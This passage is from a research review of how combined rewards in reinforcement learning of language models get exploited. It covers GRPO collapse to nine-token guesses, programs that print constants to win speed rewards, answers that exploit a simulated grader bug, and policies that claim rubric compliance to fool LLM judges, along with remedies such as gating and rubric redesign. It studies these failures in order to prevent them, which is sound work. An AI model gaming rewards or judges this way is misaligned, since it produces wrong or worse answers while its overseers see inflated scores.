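| GRPO, DRBO favoring recent improvement | 95.6 | 51.2 |
| GDPO, DRBO favoring low scores | 99.6 | 43.0 |

Accuracy tends to be lower at the highest format scores, but a format score of about 95 occurs with accuracies of both 37.5 and 51.2 percent. For DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, training with fixed weights raised the format score from 20 to 98 and nearly doubled accuracy, from 8.5 to 15.9 percent. A format score ceiling based on the failed Qwen run could have needlessly limited DeepSeek-Math's improvement.

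*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tests this more directly by training a model on a format reward alone. The share of responses with a proper answer line rose to 99 percent. When the model always chose its most likely next token, accuracy fell from 67.3 to 63.7 percent, which is within the margin of error for 300 problems. When it sampled its answers at random, accuracy rose from 42.5 to 60.3 percent, so near-perfect formatting did little harm here and may have helped.

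In Yuan's run, the conflict between format and accuracy probably came from the 3,000-token limit. Hard problems need long solutions, which may not leave room for the closing tags. After training with AMRP, the format score was 93 percent on MATH-500 but only 43 percent on AIME. A higher limit would let the policy satisfy both rewards on more problems, so the level at which format starts to displace accuracy depends on the limit and the difficulty of the problems.

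A reward for longer answers can also push responses up against a length limit. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded length, with a maximum of 256 tokens. Average length rose from 136 tokens near the start to about 250 in the second half of training. The share of responses with a properly marked answer fell from 90.0 to 10.9 percent, and accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent. The missing answers account for the whole loss in accuracy, since the model was right 65.7 percent of the time when it did answer. The model may have run out of tokens or learned to avoid committing to an answer, but the results don't show which.

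Format is therefore a case for a gate or a floor under accuracy, not a ceiling.

The conduct scores in Verma's run are harder to classify. The cost penalty counts tool calls accurately, so any harm it did was displacement. Grounding is a weaker measure, because a wrong answer copied from an irrelevant passage can get the maximum score. The grounding reward could have a proxy point, but one can't be identified from this run because all five components changed together. Verma began a run without the grounding reward, but that run ran out of memory around step 618.

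## Brevity and speed rewards combined with correctness

The runs by Yuan and Verma combined three or more rewards, so they can't show how much damage a single added reward does. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied the smallest case: a primary reward for correctness plus one auxiliary reward, each worth 0 or 1. They proved that, in a simplified model, GRPO ends up pursuing the easier reward wherever it starts. They then trained language models with rewards for short answers and fast programs, and included a constrained method adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues. (This team is not the one behind the optimistic updates described earlier.)

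### A model with an easy action and a hard one

In the model, a policy chooses among three actions. One earns nothing. The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward and sometimes earns the primary one by luck, as a short guess might. The hard action is a real attempt at the task. The easy and hard actions have the same chance of earning both rewards. In the table, that chance is 0.1, and the rest of the time the hard action earns the primary reward with probability 0.9.

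| | Easy action | Hard action |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 10% | 10% |
| Auxiliary reward only | 90% | 0% |
| Primary reward only | 0% | 81% |
| Neither | 0% | 9% |
| Average summed reward | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Average true reward | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The true reward here is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times the auxiliary reward. The hard action is correct 91 percent of the time and the easy action 10 percent, but the easy action has the higher sum because it always earns some reward.

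The theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher reward for one success than for none. If the hard action can fail and the two rewards don't always come together, GRPO's average updates push the probability of the easy action towards 1 from any starting point. The proof pairs the outcomes of the two actions. When both rewards arrive together, the actions tie. Otherwise, the easy action always earns one reward, while the hard action earns one or none. An answer's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the easy action has the higher average advantage throughout training.

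Early results can be misleading. In a run that began with the hard action at 45 percent and the easy one at 5 percent, the hard action gained first, as the useless third action died out. The easy action then rose to 99 percent after about 10,000 updates. With other settings this took a million updates, far more than any language model run uses, so the theorem doesn't establish what will happen within a realistic number of updates.

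The model also leaves out the kind of solution a developer hopes for, one that reasons briefly and is still often correct. A solution that was correct 60 percent of the time and short 80 percent of the time would receive an average reward of 1.4, more than either action in the table. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes the hard action is no more likely than a guess to be both correct and short. Such solutions exist in real brevity tasks, but training may converge on guessing before reaching them.

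### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with answers limited to 512 tokens. The brevity reward was 1 for answers under 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four answers is right.

| Reward | Pass@4, 1.7B | Tokens, 1.7B | Pass@4, 4B | Tokens, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
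| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Constrained method | 0.140 | 9 | 0.222 | 9 |
| Paid only if right and short | 0.142 | 9 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Gated | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

When the rewards were summed, both models learned to write only a boxed number, with no working. The 4B model scored 22.0 percent with four attempts, barely above its 20.7 percent with one, so its guesses for a given problem were nearly always the same.

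The policies trained on the sum of the brevity and correctness rewards scored higher on that sum than the gated policies did. The held-out rates of short answers and correct answers add up to 1.21 for the 4B model trained on the sum and 1.14 for the gated model. The brevity reward counts tokens accurately, so one valid component of the reward displaced another.

The length limit probably made the collapse worse. Both models began with answers averaging close to 512 tokens, and many must have hit the limit before reaching a result. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, Li and colleagues report that a 512-token limit cut off 92 percent of answers and left accuracy at 5 percent, compared with 54 percent under a 4,096-token limit. Under a tight limit, shortening answers helps at first even without a brevity reward, because more of them reach a result. When they trained the 30B model with the longer limit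 and rewarded answers under 512 tokens, the model trained on the summed rewards fell into the bare template and later left it. It ended at 57.9 percent accuracy, compared with 70.8 percent with correctness alone and 66.3 percent with gating.

The collapse doesn't always show up in accuracy. On the same hard problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored only 20.1 percent when trained on correctness alone and 17.2 percent when trained on the sum, but training on the sum shrank its typical answer to eight tokens. A developer would have to check the answers or their length to notice.

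Several remedies from earlier sections failed here too. The log-sigmoid gave the same result as the plain sum, as it must with yes-or-no rewards under GRPO. Standardizing each reward separately left pass@4 at 0.151 and 0.217. An adaptation of the optimal-transport rule from image generation scored 0.151 and 0.203. That rule rewards answers on the Pareto frontier, which includes short wrong answers as well as long right ones when no answer in the group is both short and right. A weak KL penalty made no difference, and a strong one stopped the models from learning.

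### Negative answers and fast programs

In a second mathematics setting, the auxiliary reward imitated a grader bug by giving 1 whenever the final answer was a negative number. Only about 5 percent of the problems have negative answers, so the component is a flawed measure with no useful range. Models trained on the sum of this reward and the correctness reward gave negative answers almost every time, and pass@4 fell to 0.026 and 0.041. With gating, pass@4 was 0.494 and 0.632, about the same as with correctness alone, and negative answers stayed as rare.

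For programming, the primary reward required a program to pass every test, and the auxiliary reward required it to run in under 60 milliseconds. A stricter version set the limit at 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met.

| Reward | Pass@4 under the 60 ms reward, 1.7B / 4B | Average running time, 1.7B / 4B | Pass@4 under the 3 ms reward, 1.7B / 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.325 / 0.593 | 359 / 486 ms | 0.325 / 0.593 |
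| Sum | 0.096 / 0.350 | 12 / 63 ms | 0.000 / 0.108 |
| Gated | 0.355 / 0.595 | 307 / 434 ms | 0.335 / 0.585 |

In one example, the model trained on the sum printed a constant without reading the input, while the gated model replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data. The share of programs that were correct and faster than the human reference rose from 16.4 to 21.5 percent for the 4B model but didn't rise for the 1.7B model.

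The judge's timing method made the speed reward easier to exploit. It ran the large, slow test last, and only for programs that had passed every earlier test. A program that failed early skipped the slow test, so its recorded time was short partly because it was wrong. Even before training, 64 percent of the smaller model's programs finished within 3 milliseconds. The speed score was therefore misleading for wrong programs, and even where it was valid, rewarding it could lead the model to favor speed over correctness.

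### Why a small weight may not help

Lowering the weight of the auxiliary reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer reward. They tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5, and every run ended with nearly all answers negative and accuracy of 2 to 3 percent, compared with 31 percent when training rewarded correctness alone.

This happens because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group. Suppose none of eight answers is right and two are negative. With an auxiliary weight of 0.1, the two negative answers get a reward of 0.1, the others get 0, and the negative answers' advantage is 1.73. With a weight of 0.5, their advantage is still 1.73, because the division cancels the weight. The weight matters only in groups that contain a right answer, and these were scarce at first. The 1.7B model began at 6.8 percent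 accuracy, so at least 57 percent of groups of eight contained no right answer.

In the two-action model, the safe auxiliary weight shrinks as the task gets harder. The table gives the largest auxiliary weight, relative to the primary weight, at which GRPO still converges to the hard action, assuming that no answer can earn both rewards.

| Success rate of the hard action | Policy starts mostly on the hard action | Policy starts mostly on the easy action |
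|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Any weight below 1 | Any weight below 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | None down to 0.001 |

This failure differs from the collapse under equal weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 1.7B model that gave only negative answers received an average reward of about 0.12, while the model trained on correctness alone would have received 0.28 under the same weights. The weighted sum ranked the two policies correctly, but GRPO still produced the worse one.

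An algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread might therefore work when the auxiliary weight is small. In the two-action model, Dr.GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the group average, chooses the hard action whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below the hard action's success rate. With a primary weight of 0.9 and an auxiliary weight of 0.1, the success rate must be above 11 percent. Both Qwen models started below that level and rose well above it when trained on correctness alone, so it is hard to predict how Dr.GRPO would perform on them with these weights. Li and colleagues tested Dr.GRPO only with equal weights, and it collapsed.

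The 0.9 to 0.1 weighting worked only on Qwen3-4B with the negative-answer reward, where pass@4 was 0.616 and negative answers stayed at 4 percent. It failed on that model with the brevity reward, and on the 1.7B model with either reward. Rubric Dropout, which omits the auxiliary reward at random, also succeeded only in that first case. Even that success may depend on when training stopped, since the 30B model trained on the equal sum kept pace with the one trained on correctness alone for most of its run before falling to 4.4 percent.

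### What the constrained baseline tested

The constrained method did as badly as the plain sum under the brevity reward, with pass@4 of 0.140 and 0.222. This looks like strong evidence against holding components at limits, but the version that Li and colleagues ran never limits brevity from above. Its reward is correctness plus ν times brevity, and after each batch

ν changes by 0.05 × (0.5 − share of short answers), but never falls below zero.

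The adaptation sets a floor on brevity, requiring at least half of the answers to be short, but it doesn't discourage the rest from being short too. It sets no floor on correctness. It also lacks the exact targets, negative multipliers and KL objective of ξ-PPO, and its threshold of 0.5 isn't based on any measurement of where brevity stops helping.

The result shows how a floor can fail. The multiplier starts at 0.5 and drops by 0.025 per batch when every answer is short, so it takes 20 batches to reach zero. During that time, the policy still earns extra reward for brevity, even though its answers are already too short. Afterwards it trains on correctness alone, but the 1.7B and 4B models never recovered. Once all the answers to a problem were the same guess, GRPO had no differences to learn from.

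The gated models met the floor, giving short answers 55 and 71 percent of the time, with accuracies of 28.2 and 43.8 percent. The constrained models ended with accuracies of 12.7 and 20.6 percent. They could have met the floor without losing as much accuracy, but training failed to find such a policy. The floor on negative answers, by contrast, made many errors unavoidable. If half the answers must be negative and only 5 percent should be, at least 45 percent of answers must be wrong.

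On two Llama models, the same constrained method kept accuracy above 60 percent under the brevity reward. Gating gave similar results, at 65.7 and 62.7 percent, while rewarding correctness alone gave 76.6 percent on both models. These models began at about 50 and 55 percent accuracy on an easier set of problems, so most groups probably contained a right answer from the start.

This experiment did not cap the brevity reward, and a suitable cap would have been hard to choose. Under several rules, at least 93 percent of the Llama models' answers were short, but accuracy was 26 to 29 percent in some runs and 55 to 62 percent in others. The weaker policies guessed in six to eight tokens, while the stronger ones fitted their reasoning into the 128 tokens allowed. Brevity, like format, has no fixed proxy point here. A minimum for correctness fits the problem better, but this experiment did not test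 one. The minimum would also have to take effect early, because adjusting a multiplier after the answers have become identical is too late.

### Trust-anchored gating

The method that Li and colleagues propose, trust-anchored gating (TAG), applies a condition to each answer instead of to the average. One reward, called the anchor, must be earned before any other counts. With correctness as the anchor P and one auxiliary reward A, the formula is

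reward = P × (1 + λA)/(1 + λ).

They set λ to 1, so a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and any wrong answer earns 0. Verma's gate for the search agent uses the same idea. A second theorem shows that, with this reward, GRPO in the two-action model converges to the hard action from any starting point if the hard action sometimes succeeds.

TAG's formula works because it gives no credit to short wrong answers and half credit to long correct ones. The rule that rewarded only answers that were both correct and short also gave wrong answers no credit, yet the policy trained with it collapsed to nine-token guesses. Before training, fewer than 1 percent of answers were both correct and short, and a lucky guess was an easy way to produce one. The rule gave no credit for a long correct solution, so it did not encourage the policy to keep reasoning while it learned to be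 brief.

With gating, the 4B model's pass@4 was still 5 points lower than with correctness alone, and its single-attempt accuracy fell from 50.3 to 43.8 percent. Suppose a group has five short right answers, one long right answer and two wrong ones. The average reward is 0.69, so the long right answer, which earns 0.5, gets a negative advantage. Training therefore discourages long work on problems the model can solve quickly, and this may carry over to harder problems. For the 1.7B model, the share of answers that were short and wrong rose from 7 percent with correctness alone to 39 percent with gating. Accuracy stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 percent as λ varied from 0.25 to 4.

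TAG also includes a procedure for choosing the anchor. The developer trains a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measures how far each copy has moved, using the KL divergence per token of the copy's own answers. The developer picks the reward that moved its copy least. This assumes that an exploitable reward will pull the model towards answers it would almost never have given before. The auxiliary rewards moved the models between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so the procedure chose correctness every time.

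That outcome depends heavily on dividing the divergence by the number of tokens. On the 1.7B model, the divergence per token was 3.47 for the brevity reward and 0.29 for correctness. If the copy trained for brevity wrote nine tokens per answer and the copy trained for correctness wrote 300, the totals per answer would be about 31 and 87, and brevity would have become the anchor. Brevity would also have become the anchor on the 4B model if the divergence had been measured in the opposite direction, on the starting model's answers.

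A reward may cause little drift only because the model already does what it rewards. If 95 percent of answers are correctly formatted before training, a format reward barely changes the model and could be chosen as the anchor instead of correctness. Well-formatted wrong answers would then earn half the maximum reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with true quality. In all their settings, a developer would have chosen correctness as the priority without a test.

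The gate needs a single primary reward, and many composite rewards have none. A proper refusal of a dangerous request might earn nothing if helpfulness were the primary reward, and refusing everything would earn half the maximum if harmlessness were. A flawed primary reward is also a risk, because every other reward depends on it. The experiments used only yes-or-no rewards, so a learned score would need a cutoff before it could act as this kind of gate.

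### Whether a wrong program should earn credit for speed

A larger programming experiment isolates the effect of rewarding wrong programs for speed. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Meta's code model CWM 32B on about 1,000 competition problems. In the comparison below, a program counted as fast if its average rank on the timed tests was within the top 30 percent of human solutions.

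| Program | Sum | Correctness first | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and fast | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right but slow | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong but fast | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and slow | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first two rules differ in the reward they give a fast but wrong program, and the second also applies a slightly stricter test of correctness. The results are percentages of single attempts at 302 test problems. The "fast" columns count correct programs that ranked in the faster half of human solutions.

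| Reward | Correct, 7B | Correct and fast, 7B | Correct, 32B | Correct and fast, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 46.9 | 20.6 | 71.5 | 35.6 |
| Sum | 35.8 | 25.4 | 68.3 | 49.9 |
| Correctness first | 47.6 | 29.8 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| All or nothing | 46.2 | 31.3 | 70.2 | 50.4 |

On the 7B model, rewarding incorrect programs for speed lowered correctness by 12 points and also produced fewer programs that were both correct and fast. Differences above about 2 points exceed the usual variation between training runs. Rewarding speed alone resulted in no correct programs. Alternating between separate correctness and speed tasks did worse than adding the two rewards together.

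The 32B model lost only about 2 points of correctness with the sum, and its share of fast correct programs was as high as with the other rules. A stronger model solves more problems, so there are probably fewer groups in which a fast wrong program is the best answer. Chambon and colleagues also don't divide advantages by the spread of rewards, which keeps those groups from having an outsized effect. Weighting an easy reward and a hard one equally therefore did limited damage over 10,000 steps, although the two-action theorem predicts a complete takeover in the long run.

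The all-or-nothing rule is essentially the one that collapsed in the brevity experiment, but it was among the best here. The difference may be that a mathematics answer can be right by luck, while a program that prints a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests. If the policy has no easy way to earn the primary reward, it can earn the joint reward only by solving the problem.

Speed is also hard to measure. When Chambon and colleagues repeatedly timed unchanged programs on the machines used for training, a program's rank against human solutions varied by an average of 41 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Even after they moved the timing to isolated machines and generated larger tests, a fast-or-slow verdict usually worked better than a score with ten levels, which worked better than a continuous one. They believe the levels filter out some of the remaining timing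 noise, and they link the success of the fast-or-slow verdict to an earlier observation that yes-or-no rewards can help avoid hidden reward hacking.

Gating didn't fully protect correctness on unfamiliar problems. On LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the 7B model trained with the all-or-nothing rule solved 40.6 percent of problems, compared with 44.2 percent after ordinary correctness training. For the 32B model, the figures were 53.9 and 56.4 percent. Each gap is within the uncertainty for a benchmark of that size, but every speed-trained model scored below its correctness-trained counterpart, and the 32B model's loss was concentrated on the hardest problems.

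## Rubrics with many separately scored criteria

Gating works when one reward clearly comes first. Open-ended medical and scientific questions often have no answer key to provide such a reward, so developers train on a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do or avoid. A language model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, so each criterion is a separate component of the reward. In RubricHub, a widely used collection of machine-written rubrics, a medical rubric has between 8 and 67 criteria, and about 30 on average.

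### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

If criterion k has weight wₖ, and the judge's verdict gₖ is 1 for met and 0 for unmet, the reward is

R = (w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

For something the answer should avoid, the verdict is 1 when the answer avoids it.

In this constructed example, a user describes crushing chest pain. One criterion, worth 5 points, requires the answer to include "call an ambulance now". Ten minor criteria, worth 1 point each, cover items such as a list of risk factors or a reminder to book a follow-up.

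| Answer | Ambulance | Minor criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 3 of 10 | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| Long | No | 10 of 10 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

The judge scores every criterion correctly here, yet the more dangerous answer receives the higher reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which introduced an early version of the method, tells the model that writes the rubrics to label a criterion essential if its omission "invalidates the response". In a weighted sum, however, the omission only lowers the score, and points from other criteria can make up the difference.

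*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this incentive before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded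 answers to test prompts against the same criteria, so any difference from the training judge's scores came from the judge.

Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
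| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both judges accepted partial answers to multi-part requirements, credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near there. Training against GPT-4o-mini's flawed scores helped at first and then hurt, much as it did with the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

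A policy can also get credit from a judge by claiming to have met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly asserted that its answers met the rubric, even when the required derivation was missing. By step 600, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2 percent of prompts, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between answers to those prompts.

To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained and original models' answers, both with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

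| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' composition explains the decline. About 90 percent of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6 percent rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The answers nearly tripled in length. This is displacement, because an answer can meet a criterion, such as mentioning a symptom, while the added material makes the answer worse. Setting a floor would be hard here because the rubrics barely measure the qualities that declined.

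The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions to the panel's judges, which were to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. As the policy met more of the criteria for including content, its answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The lower factual rating may therefore be mostly due to length, though readers would still see more false claims. On HealthBench's questions, the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24.

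### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the judge's errors harder to exploit by randomly dropping a share of each prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step, while keeping at least three. The reward scores every answer to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare the answers. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

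Omitting criteria during training is meant to discourage shortcuts, such as using a fixed set of headings to satisfy "well organized" on every prompt. If each update omits a random half of the criteria, an answer that leads its group on only one criterion loses that lead in half of the updates, while an answer that leads on ten nearly always keeps some of its lead. Yang and colleagues present this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

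Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge, then scored on separate benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The baseline used the full rubric throughout.

| Criteria omitted | Medical, best score | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best checkpoint would have given a score ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Finding that checkpoint requires regular grading by the gold judge, which costs twenty times as much as the training judge.

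The medical gain is also uncertain, because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4B model on medical prompts with half the criteria omitted. Its two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, compared with 23.2 for the run with the full rubric. For the 8B model, omitting 60 percent of the medical criteria did slightly worse than omitting none.

Dropout doesn't remove the incentive to compensate for a missed criterion. In the chest-pain example, the long answer leads by two points on the full rubric and still leads by one point on average when half the criteria are dropped. This may help explain why the method mostly failed in Li and colleagues' tests with a single auxiliary reward.

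### Checking that credited content is present

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether judges notice when required content is missing. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could justify the credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. In one example from the paper, a criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

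In MetaRubric, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1 on three questions: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content appears, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three, so an answer with a satisfaction score of 0.9 and a content score of 0 gets 0. Between stages of training, the method rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy often fails. A separate reward checks whether a small model can answer factual questions using only the policy's answer.

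The baseline was GRPO with a fixed judge and rubric. MetaRubric raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, from 72.4 to 78.4 percent, and its accuracy score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 10.56 to 13.02. But Dr.GRPO reached 76.6 percent and 13.28 without any of MetaRubric's additions, so a developer could get much of the improvement by switching to that algorithm.

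Removing the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench score by 1.22 points, about half of MetaRubric's gain over the baseline, though each result comes from one run. The checks also rely on the judge to detect missing content, which it did poorly in the deletion test. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces this dependence by checking criteria with code where possible, and reports fewer false credits that a policy could exploit.

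### Grouping criteria that must hold together

Even a perfect judge would prefer the long answer in the chest-pain example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses this by changing how the verdicts are combined. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that correspond to stages of the task, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer meets a specified condition, such as delaying urgent care.

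Suppose the ambulance criterion forms a group with the three minor criteria that the short answer meets. That group is worth 8 points, and the remaining groups are worth 7 in total. The short answer then scores 0.53 and the long one 0.47, so the order reverses. But the rubric still adds the group scores together, so the long answer would win by 0.54 to 0.46 if the ambulance criterion were worth only 3 points.

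The main medical experiment used Qwen3-4B and two scores. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness measures whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, based on separate criteria written by physicians. Training used neither set of criteria.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
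| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria counted triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing how the criteria were combined helped, while shorter answers and heavier weights on critical criteria did not. But a judge that read the whole list of criteria and gave a single score from 1 to 10 did about as well as the full method. So no longer rewarding each criterion separately may matter more than requiring every criterion in a group to be met.

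The full method recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost. Its answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's, because extra material could earn credit in another group. In blind comparisons that produced a clear winner, one judge preferred the untrained model 33 percent of the time and another preferred it 80 percent. Supervised training on RubricHub's example answers scored higher on appropriateness, at 66.3.

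The weighted sum isn't harmful on every task. Appropriateness also fell in science and dialogue, but it rose by 16 points in writing.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) penalizes the policy directly for unnecessary material. The method splits an answer into units of about one sentence and counts a unit only if it is factually correct and contributes enough to the rubric. Precision, P, is the share of units that count. The reward is a harmonic mean of P and rubric coverage, C, which equals 2PC/(P + C) when the two are weighted equally. With equal weights, an answer with coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5.

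They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts. The model trained on coverage alone won 10.6 percent of comparisons with the original model. The model trained on the combined reward, which adds the qualities that coverage misses, won 68.0 percent, with similar coverage and much shorter answers. This is the strongest result among these methods. The comparisons used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which favor the qualities this reward targets, but the model trained on the combined reward also won under other instructions.

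### Why a threshold for each criterion fits poorly

Constrained PPO learns one multiplier per component and can adjust each one many times. Mahmoud and colleagues used medical prompts with more than 300,000 criteria in total, most of which apply to only one question each. They trained for five passes through the data, so a multiplier for one of those criteria would get five updates, each based on 16 answers. Estimating the limits would be even harder, because every prompt would need its own surface, and even a quadratic surface for 30 components has 496 coefficients.

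An answer's score on a yes-or-no criterion also can't be held at an intermediate level. A target of 0.6 for "advises seeing a doctor" would mean that 40 percent of answers should omit the advice, whether or not the patient needs it. A developer could instead limit the average score for a type of criterion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the share of safety disclaimers the policy supplied rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, while its compliance with criteria that prohibit something fell from 59.4 to 53.0 percent. A developer could set a minimum for average compliance with the prohibitions, although this would depend on the judge's accuracy and on the rubric listing the right prohibitions.

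Capping the total reward wouldn't stop high scores on some criteria from making up for failures on others. With a cap of 0.53 in the chest-pain example, the long answer could miss two minor criteria and still tie with the answer that includes advice to call an ambulance. Quality may also start to fall too early in training for a cap to be useful. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps of training on the weighted sum, so capping the reward at the level where appropriateness peaked would have prevented most of the training.

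No study appears to hold a rubric reward at a measured turning point, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training. They sample ten answers per prompt from the policy while it can see the rubric, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, whereas GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until about the end of training.

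The signal detects errors by the judge but not gaps in the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the signal kept improving through the final checkpoint, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

Other work monitors training or adjusts the weights. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge, finds the step when the policy begins to exploit them, and has an AI agent look for that step in the training logs. *Focal Reward* (2026) estimates how fully the best current answers satisfy each criterion and shifts weight towards criteria with room for improvement. This reweighting works for criteria that apply to only one prompt, but it sets no limit on any criterion.

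Stopping at the first decline can also be premature. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own rubrics and train on them for three rounds. The first round improved its reasoning but made it worse at research tasks that require searching. Later rounds recovered much of that loss, and the third gave the best overall results.
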